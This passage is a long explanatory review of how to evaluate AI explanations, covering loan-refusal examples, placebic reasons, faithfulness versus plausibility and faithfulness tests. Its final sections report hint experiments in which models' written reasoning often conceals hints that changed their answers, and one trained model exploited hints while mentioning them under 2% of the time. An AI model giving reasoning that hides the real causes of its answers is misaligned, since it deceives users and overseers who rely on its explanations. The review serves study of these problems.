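# How to judge an AI explanation: stated uncertainty, openness to challenge, and comprehension by non-experts

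## What AI explanations are and whom they have served

An AI explanation is the account a person receives of why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why a lender's model scored an application low, a diagnostic tool flagged a scan, or a chatbot gave a certain answer. The field that develops these accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the aim, which is older than the name, back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a substantial explanation component. Programs of that period mostly followed rules that people had written, so an explanation could state the rule that applied. A current model may hold millions or billions of numerical settings that no one chose by hand. Nobody can read a reason directly from those settings, so a person or another program has to construct an explanation.

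A constructed explanation can fail even when the decision is sound. Four questions help to find the failures. Does the explanation match what the system does? Does it show what is uncertain? Does it let the reader check and contest the result? Does a lay reader (someone without training in AI or statistics) understand it correctly?

### A refused loan

In an invented example, a person applies for a loan, and the lender's model estimates the chance of repayment at 0.58. The lender approves applications that score 0.60 or more, so it refuses this one. In its letter, the lender gives high debt relative to income as the reason and says it would have approved the loan if the applicant's existing repayments had been 200 euros a month lower. The letter doesn't include the score or the threshold.

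Nobody can tell from this short, helpful-looking letter alone whether debt actually drove the score, how certain the 0.58 is, or whether the lender had the right repayment figure.

### The forms an explanation takes

The reason in the letter resembles a shortened feature attribution, an explanation that states how much each input, such as income, pushed the output up or down. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for calculating attributions. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this case among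 the inputs. Each input's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could enter the calculation.

Suppose the lender's average applicant scores 0.70, again an invented figure. SHAP would then divide the drop of 0.12 among the inputs, perhaps assigning −0.10 to debt relative to income, −0.05 to a short time in the current job and +0.03 to a clean payment record. These contributions add up to the full drop, so the result looks like a balanced set of accounts. In practice the exact calculation is hard, and several of Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume that the inputs vary independently, which debt and income seldom do.

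The sentence about 200 euros is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such explanations for automated decisions. Their first example was also a loan, refused at an income of £30,000 and available at £45,000. Their definition holds every other input constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. They note that a decision can have several counterfactuals and that the smallest change may not be the most useful, since the person may be unable to make it. In the invented case, another year in the same job might also have raised the score past 0.60, but the applicant would not learn this from the letter.

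A counterfactual explanation can be true without showing anything about how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues count this as an advantage, because companies want to protect their methods. But Martens and colleagues point out that telling an applicant what income would have led to approval can reveal a bank's cut-off.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can generate both an answer and an explanation of it. If a user asks a chatbot why it recommended one loan over another, the reply is a self-explanation. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. This reasoning can shape the answer, while an explanation given afterward cannot. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, define the faithfulness of a self-explanation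 as how accurately the model's generated reasoning reflects its internal decision-making. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, notes that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer, and that the same question can produce different explanations on different runs. Still, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do, although 5–15% of them are highly misleading.

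A refusal letter differs from all of these because people at the lender decide what goes into it. Its wording may come from SHAP, a search for counterfactuals or a list of stock reasons, and the applicant cannot see which. The applicant may also read "high debt relative to income" as a verdict on their finances, though strictly it is a claim about a model. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict repayment well from inputs that correlate with it but don't cause it, so an accurate account of the model's decision may be a poor explanation of why the applicant is not creditworthy.

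### Four kinds of reader

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) groups readers of AI explanations by what they know and what they want. The groups are developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and "subjects", the people affected by decisions. Chatbot users don't fit neatly into any of these groups. The table below lists them alongside engineers, professionals and people affected by decisions, and omits auditors.

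| Reader | What the reader knows | What the reader wants | In or near the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who debugs | The model, but often little about lending | To find and fix faults | A developer checking how the model handles debt |
| Professional who decides with the tool | Lending, but little about the model | To judge an output and to justify the decision | A loan officer with 0.58 on the screen |
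| Person decided about | Their own circumstances, and usually little else | To understand, contest or improve the result | The applicant with the letter |
| Chatbot user | Anything from nothing to a great deal | To judge whether to rely on an answer | Someone asking a chatbot if the refusal makes sense |

Finance professionals are a middle case between AI specialists and the general public. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), they are often comfortable with numbers without being AI specialists, and they need explanations they can put into a file note to a supervisor or an answer to a regulator. The loan applicant has no such file, and the chatbot user often has none either. The chatbot user also acts on the output directly, without a loan officer in between.

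The field's usual term, "end user", hides these differences. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) uses it for both chatbot users and healthcare professionals. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) define the end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes decisions based on it, which describes a loan officer better than an applicant. A company can therefore truthfully say that it explains its model to end users even if the applicants it rejects get no explanation.

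Researchers partly disagree about which form of explanation suits which reader. Dhar and colleagues match attribution to developers and validators, and counterfactuals to operators, validators and subjects, but they base this on judgement, not an experiment. Martens and colleagues go further, using a SHAP explanation given to a rejected lay applicant as their example of an incoherent explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues were more hopeful, and thought that laypeople might be comfortable with a small number of weighted features. The two views differ less than they seem to, since a full SHAP chart and a letter giving one reason in plain words are both attributions of a sort.

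### Why the methods suit engineers

*Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) makes the best-known complaint about the field, that most AI researchers were "building explanatory agents for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". The paper adapts an argument by Alan Cooper, a writer on software design, that programs serve their users badly because programmers design them for themselves. It warns that explanation research risked failing its users in the same way.

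To support the charge, Miller and colleagues scored the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the seventeen papers on topic, eleven cited no suitable research on how people explain things to one another. Fourteen had a method to evaluate, and four of those used data from behavioural studies with people. The researchers call their survey lightweight, and a list this short can only illustrate their point.

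According to psychological research, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and they expect one or two causes in reply. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. A chart of how much each of sixty inputs contributed to the decision does not answer that question. People also judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by how likely the cited cause is to be true, so a plausible explanation can satisfy them even if it does not accurately reflect how the system reached its decision.

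The complaint applies only partly to LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues did consider readers other than engineers. Their opening illustration shows a doctor looking at a prediction of flu, with sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They also ran experiments with non-experts, and Miller and colleagues praise the work for its human studies. But participants in those experiments had to choose the better of two models and repair a bad one, which are an engineer's tasks, and the flu example doesn't include the patient as a reader.

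An explanation can help an engineer fix a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer who sees this can clean the data and retrain the model. A loan applicant shown a similar list for a lender's model could not change the model, and might not recognise that anything was wrong.

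Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations and found that most deployed explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them for debugging. Of the eight deployments they tabulate, five serve engineers, three serve professionals, and none serves the people the decisions are about. In one, loan officers receive attributions for a loan-repayment model. The organisation evaluates these attributions by completeness, a mathematical property (roughly, whether the contributions add up to the output), and does not test what the officers understood. The only counterfactual explanations in the table, for a model of access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, go to engineers.

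The interviews suggest that explanations stayed with engineers for practical reasons as well as out of habit. Explanations often contradicted the judgement of subject experts, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidence in the data. Engineers could treat such a contradiction as a warning, but a company would hesitate to send a customer an explanation that experts disputed. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to compute, and some explanations risked exposing private data. Many organisations had also never decided what purpose they wanted explanations to serve.

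These interviews are several years old, and there is less recent evidence than the frequency of the claim suggests. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) repeats the finding about debugging but cites Bhatt and colleagues for it. It also cites research in which data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, so the explanations have not served even their intended readers especially well. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds that the methods still favour developers. It cites a review in which 97% of papers presented their explanations as serving users, but most ran no user study.

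Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how often papers across the whole literature test their explanations with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 mentioned some form of human evaluation in the title or abstract. They read these and counted 128, or 0.7% of the total, that had tested an explanation with people. The search would miss any paper that mentions its user study only in the body of the text, so the figure is better read as a minimum. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated with users, which still leaves four in five with no evidence that anyone understood the explanation.

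### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, has tried to set out what an AI explanation should give its reader. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) is the final version of its report. NIST has announced no later revision, and its web page *AI Research* (2020), last updated in March 2026 and no longer maintained, still lists the September 2021 text as final. NIST is, however, revising its broader *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023), which lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The international standards body ISO (2025) has since published its own technical specification on explainability.

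The first principle, "explanation", requires only that a system supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Phillips and colleagues set no quality standard for it, so the refusal letter meets it simply by containing a reason. The four questions can be asked only once this principle is met, but meeting it does not settle any of them.

"Explanation accuracy" requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision, since the lender may be right to refuse the applicant even if it gives the wrong reason for its model's score of 0.58. They also allow a brief explanation to omit detail its audience would not need, which leaves open how much a lender may omit.

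The "Meaningful" principle requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation, so it covers comprehension by lay readers only when they are the intended recipients. A SHAP chart that a developer reads correctly satisfies the principle for the developer, but the same chart may fail it when sent to an applicant.

"Knowledge limits" comes closest to the question about uncertainty, but it is narrower. Under this principle, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The report's example is a bird identification program that gives no species name when the picture shows an apple or is too blurred. A loan model that gave no score to very unusual applicants would also follow the principle, but the principle does not require a lender to tell an applicant who was scored that 0.58 was just below the cutoff. Phillips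 and colleagues knew of little work on evaluating knowledge limits and left the subject out of their review of evaluation methods.

None of the four principles requires that a reader be able to contest the result. Phillips and colleagues mention in their conclusion that meaningful and accurate explanations make appeals possible, but such explanations may not be enough for the applicant. The letter could be clear and true to the model, and the model could be working well within its limits, even though the lender had entered a repayment for a debt the applicant finished paying off last year. The applicant would need to see the figure the lender used to discover the error.

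## Honest and decorative explanations

A refusal letter can convince a loan applicant without reflecting how the lender's model made the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They complain in this opinion piece about language technology that researchers often confuse the two or don't state which one they are measuring.

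An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that developers attach to a model and train on human-written explanations. The generator learns to produce what a person would write about such a case, but nothing guarantees that its text reflects the model's own process. If a lender trained one on ten years of loan officers' letters, the new letters would sound like a loan officer wrote them, regardless of what had lowered the applicant's score.

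Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. An explanation can also improve readers' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights text as the supposed reason for its answer, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing and so would accept more right answers, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

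Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They describe a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An odd explanation would give the judge grounds for doubt, and with no explanation the judge would at least know that the model's reasons were unknown. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge has no such warning. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which such misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

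Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model that a loan applicant cannot run.

### A test for decoration

A decorative explanation satisfies its reader but would read the same if the system had decided for other reasons. One can test for this by keeping the decision the same, changing its cause, and checking whether the wording changes. In the loan case, for example, debt counted 0.10 against the applicant and a short time in the current job counted 0.05. Suppose the lender could send any of three letters.

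In the false letter, the lender gives too many recent credit applications as the reason, which the model does not use. If the lender picked that reason without looking at the model, the letter would read the same whatever the real cause was, so it is decorative. But a false letter can occasionally pass the test. If a programmer had swapped the labels for debt and income, the wording would change with the cause but be wrong whenever either was the cause. Such a letter is unfaithful but not decorative, and an auditor could trace the error because it is consistent.

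In the empty letter, the lender writes that it refused the application "based on our criteria". This is true of any refusal under any criteria, so the applicant cannot show it to be wrong.

The selective letter is harder to judge. It mentions only the applicant's short time in the job, which did lower the score. If it had not, the lender would have had to write something else. But the letter would be the same if the missing 0.10 had come from the applicant's postcode instead of debt, so it is informative about the smaller cause and decorative about the larger one.

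The letter the applicant actually received is also incomplete, as any short letter must be. It gives debt as the reason and omits the job. If the largest influence changes, a lender that always names it will change the wording of its letter, but a lender that names whichever influence is most convenient may not. The applicant cannot tell from one letter which policy the lender follows.

### Reasons without content

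Psychologists studied empty reasons long before anyone used them to explain AI. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, called them "placebic", after the placebo. In their experiment, a researcher approached 120 adults who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. The researcher gave some of them no reason, some a placebic reason ("because I have to make copies") and the rest a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the researcher had more.

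| Share of people who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agreed out of habit to a favour that came with a reason, without attending to what the reason was. When the favour was large, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, a finding that popular accounts usually leave out.

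The experiment is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), pooled the small and large favours and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the placebic reason and 62.5% with a real one. The placebic reason adds 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, so the true effect could easily be zero. For small favours alone the gap is 33 points, with a standard error of 14, but it rests on 30 people and is one of many comparisons the researchers could have made. Gelman concludes that the data are too noisy to support the claim, though he doesn't call it false.

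*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three further studies at copying machines. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was something the asker could control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it wasn't ("because I feel really sick"), which suggests that they were listening. The next two, partial replications with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Folkes used different wording and conditions, so the failure is not decisive. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. If that is right, an empty letter should work less well on a loan applicant than on someone choosing a film, because a refused loan matters more.

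Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw fuller ones that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw fuller ones. Eight of the ten who saw placebic explanations also agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable.

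Participants' choices followed the same pattern. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. However, the placebic text also assured users that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", which is more than an empty reason. With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues did not test their results statistically. The fuller explanations, which the study called real, earned the most trust, but they were plausible descriptions of a calculation that never took place, because the app was a dummy with no algorithm behind it.

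*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger test that measured learning as well as opinion. The researchers divided 189 people in the United States into three equal groups, which received no explanations, placebic explanations or "actionable" explanations, which carried new information about the underlying model. Participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each one, and then took a test of ten more without help. For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic text stated that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which would read the same whatever made 70 the right answer. The actionable text gave the reason, that someone with a long lifespan gains from higher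 monthly payments.

On the test, people who had read actionable explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebic explanations and 2.87 years for those who had received none. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant, and the placebic group did no better than the group that received no explanations. The advantage of actionable explanations over none was significant in the bonuses participants earned for accuracy, but not in their average error.

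Shymanski and colleagues also asked participants for their opinions. Ratings of satisfaction with the AI agent were equivalent for placebic and actionable explanations, within half a point on a seven-point scale. Their abstract reports more generally that users were equally satisfied with both, but only one of the three statements behind the rating was about the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. The study established neither a difference nor an equivalence in satisfaction with the practice session or in how much the explanations seemed to help. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebic explanations to leave people more satisfied with their practice than no explanations, but they did not find this. The study gives good evidence that placebic explanations teach nothing, and weaker evidence that people like them as much as actionable ones.

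Other experiments had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues summarise one, by Pias and colleagues, in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, by Liu, they increased trust only when readers thought a human had written the explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some were given "bogus" explanations of an AI's predictions, which were plausible but had low faithfulness. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation. Empty or bogus explanations can therefore persuade people, but a company could not rely on them to do so.

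### Choosing among true reasons

An institution that can choose among several true reasons does not need to give an empty one. A refusal can have several counterfactuals, and other kinds of explanation also leave a choice. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that different explanation methods can yield different explanations, and that a single method can yield several. Martens and colleagues add that running an approximate SHAP calculation twice on the same case may produce two different sets of important inputs.

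Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn about what this freedom allows in recourse explanations, which tell people what they could change to get a better decision next time. Their term recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses of the same data and reports one that gives a publishable result. Every reported number may be correct, but readers are misled because they don't know what the researcher left out. A lender can likewise pick the true explanation that suits it. A lender that also sells debt-consolidation loans, for example, would profit more from telling an applicant about debt than about time in a job. In the invented case, debt also happens to be the main cause, so the applicant could not tell whether the lender cited it for that reason or for profit. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead of offering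 only feasible steps.

An institution can also hide a reason it should not have used by choosing which true explanation to give. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank writes to a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, had held her job ten years longer and had asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately leaves out that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man. Everything in the letter is true, but she can't tell from it that her gender affected the decision. To catch this, someone has to compare the letter with the other explanations the bank could have sent.

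Providers can also manipulate the explanation methods themselves, so even an explanation that a standard tool produced is not certain to be faithful.

### Whether plausibility should count at all

Since readers cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it, researchers might stop scoring explanations by their plausibility, or how convincing they are. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues against this common practice. In a review it cites, 68 of the 181 papers that evaluated a new explanation method with numbers used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Usually a program compares the inputs an explanation highlights with those a person marked as important. The paper rejects six reasons for relying on such scores, assuming throughout that the explanations are already reasonably faithful.

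One of these reasons is that plausible explanations are easier to understand. The paper accepts this but denies that understanding requires plausibility. Its example is a model that tells bees from flies in photographs by the flower in the background. No biologist would identify a bee that way, but highlighting the flower and adding a line of text to describe it makes the model's reasoning clear.

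A plausible explanation does not necessarily make a model more transparent. A plausibility score compares the explanation with human opinion, so it cannot replace a faithfulness score, which compares the explanation with the model. The paper gives a similar answer to the argument that people already judge one another's explanations by plausibility. A model may reach decisions in ways no person would, so a human explanation is the wrong standard for judging a model's.

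Supporters also expect plausible explanations to build trust. The paper separates trust in a single output from trust in the whole system, and argues that convincing explanations of wrong outputs raise the first and eventually damage the second. It also considers the accuracy of a person who accepts the AI's answer with probability p and otherwise decides alone. If p has nothing to do with whether the AI is right, the pair's accuracy is p × (AI accuracy) + (1 − p) × (human accuracy), a weighted average that can never exceed the better of the two. With an AI at 90%, a person at 80% and p at 0.7, the pair reaches 87%. Plausibility helps only if explanations look worse when the AI is wrong, so that the person accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. If the person accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and is right 80% of the time on the rest, the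 pair reaches about 95%.

The two remaining reasons for valuing plausible explanations are that they show the model has learned sensible features and that they signal a good prediction. The paper replies that training a model to use sensible features improves the model, not the method that explains it, and that nothing in current methods ties plausibility to correctness. Earlier work by the same researchers found no difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions on two medical imaging tasks. They also compared sixteen explanation methods on brain scans and found that methods with higher average plausibility produced misleading explanations more often. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because they defined a misleading explanation as a highly plausible one for a prediction that was probably wrong. If the predictions stay the same, raising plausibility across the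 board will almost inevitably produce more such explanations.

The evidence that plausibility sways people comes from a study of 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours with an AI's help. They rated the explanations 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final decision matched the AI's, and 3.82 when it did not. But they were rating how closely the highlighted area matched their own clinical judgement, so doctors who already agreed with the AI may have given higher ratings for that reason.

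One objection is that an explanation cannot inform anyone if nobody finds it credible. Martens and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that people may reject good AI outputs if the explanations clash with how they understand the problem. They describe a credit officer who believes that only income matters, receives SHAP values for twenty inputs, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

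The reply is right about credibility, but credibility can mean two things. A reader may believe that the model used a certain reason without thinking it a good reason. The bee example depends on this difference. A loan applicant who learned that a postcode had lowered the score might also find the reason absurd and still be convinced that the lender's model used it. That reason would be the most useful thing in the letter, but a method tuned to please readers would tend to remove it. Plausibility, if it means agreement with the reader's views, is therefore a poor criterion. The reader does need to be able to believe that the explanation describes the model, and a lender can help by adding context and evidence without changing the reason. The paper still gives plausibility a limited role, as a step in measuring whether explanations help people catch errors or biases.

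### Intent and effect

A lender could send any of the three letters without meaning to mislead. The false reason might come from a template that nobody updated when the model changed, the empty one from caution about trade secrets, and the selective one from software that returns the first counterfactual it finds. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's comparison with p-hacking is consistent with this, since a researcher who reports the best-looking of several analyses may sincerely believe the result.

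*Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes how designers can deliberately build interfaces that deceive users for someone else's benefit. But Eiband and colleagues also suggest a harmless purpose for placebic text, as a placeholder until a system knows enough about a new user to give a real explanation. Even then, a user who took the placeholder for a real reason could trust the system more without having learned anything about it.

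Intent matters when a regulator or court decides whether to punish a lender or only correct it, but intent is hard to prove from outside. The effect is easier to establish, because an auditor who can see both the letters and the causes of the decisions can check whether the letters match the causes. If they do not, and the lender keeps sending the same letters after seeing the audit, it can no longer call the mismatch an accident.

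## Testing whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour

An auditor checking the refusal letter has no known correct explanation to compare it with, but researchers can get one from a very simple model. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, used a model that identifies handwritten digits by adding up weighted pixels, so anyone can read off how much each pixel contributed to an answer. They altered the weights to make the top left corner the largest contributor to every digit's score. This raised all the digits' scores by the same amount, so the model's answers didn't change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. A correct explanation now had to rank the corner first, even though it contains no part of the digit. The explanations' score on a popular test, which checks whether the most important pixel lies in the area around the object,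 fell from 100% to 0%. Wang and Wang knew that the explanations were right and the test score was misleading because they could read the weights.

Nobody can read a large language model this way, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, as Sun explains in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). They change something, run the model again and compare the result with the explanation. This can show that an explanation is false, but an explanation that passes may still be wrong about what the experiment did not change.

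### Changing the input

The sentence about 200 euros is the easiest part of the letter to check. An auditor with access to the lender's model can enter the application again with repayments 200 euros lower. The sentence is true if the score reaches 0.60 and false if it falls short, even at 0.59.

Researchers usually check a feature attribution by removing inputs according to their rank. Sun describes two common versions. In a comprehensiveness test, the model's confidence should fall when the top-ranked inputs are removed. In a sufficiency test, the prediction should stay the same when only those inputs remain. Both tests are hard to apply to a loan model that cannot score an application without a debt figure. The auditor has to substitute a value, such as the average applicant's debt, and may create an applicant unlike any in the model's training data. The score could then change because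 the application is unusual, even if debt is unimportant.

Wang and Wang show that a removal test can mislead. They masked the pixels of photographs in order of importance, on the usual assumption that a better ranking makes an image classifier fail sooner. One ranking came from Grad-CAM, a widely used method for highlighting the regions behind a classification, and the other was random. The classifier failed sooner under the random ranking, but Wang and Wang do not conclude that the random explanation was better. It probably failed sooner because random masking removes pixels all over the picture, while Grad-CAM's ranking removes one region and leaves the rest intact.

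A self-explanation is free text, so researchers cannot test it simply by deleting the inputs it highlights. Sun describes a test by Atanasova and colleagues that inserts a word into the question instead. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the word. Later versions also measure shifts in the probability of each answer, or change a whole concept instead of adding a word. Mayne and colleagues object that random words produce irrelevant or incoherent questions, and that changing one thing at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how several factors combine. When they applied an existing concept-level method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records.

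Researchers can also alter the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or added a mistake, then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably played little part in it. That inference is weaker for a capable model, which may recover from the mistake or not need the missing steps. Tutek and colleagues trained models to forget the knowledge behind a single step, then checked whether the answer changed. But Sun cites later work in which forgetting irrelevant content also changed the scores substantially, so general damage to the model may explain part of the result.

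Sun reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that many of these tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. An answer and an explanation could agree even if separate internal processes produced them, so a pass is limited evidence that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. A failure is still informative, because an applicant can reject a letter that contradicts the model's behaviour without knowing anything about the model's internals.

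### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers supply one cause of the model's answer themselves, so they know at least one thing a full explanation should mention. Turpin and colleagues made the approach well known in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, Turpin's team biased language models' answers to multiple-choice questions either by making option A correct in every worked example or by having the user say that a certain answer seemed right. The models often switched to the favoured answer, and their reasoning typically didn't mention the bias.

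Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, illustrate the problem with a model asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. With the options in one order, the model answered that it was plausible, and its explanation was that throw-ins are common in football. With the order reversed, it answered that the sentence was implausible, and its explanation was that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. Neither explanation mentions the order of the options.

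In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, training led a model to exploit hints more often, and its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

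Young then tested twelve models with openly available weights on 498 exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. A model whose answers vary between runs might also switch by chance, so the hint may have had no influence in some of these cases. Five of the hints were added text, and they produced 10,276 switches. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning in each case and judged whether it acknowledged the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

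DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The increase is therefore poor evidence that the model's reasoning became more faithful.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), shows how much the result depends on the judge. It scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Having a panel of three language models check the cases the search had missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods for each kind of hint.

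| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by keyword search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

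The two methods differ most on whether the reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the keyword search and panel found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. A keyword search counts a mention of the opinion even when the reasoning then argues for the same answer on other grounds. The choice of method also changes the rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve models under the keyword search and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. A published acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the model.

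In *Lie to Me*, Young also used keywords to search for the hint and found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword matching is crude, but the gap appears in all twelve models. A chatbot user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

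Hint tests also require models whose answers change in response to hints. Mayne and colleagues describe a "vanishing signal problem" in which planted cues change fewer answers as models improve, leaving researchers with fewer cases to score. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hints still influenced the open-weight models that Young tested in early 2026, at average rates from 20.2% to 44.6%. But if a model ignores every planted hint, the test gives no information about its explanations, which could still be wrong about the ordinary causes of its answers.

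### Reasoning that never mentions the hint

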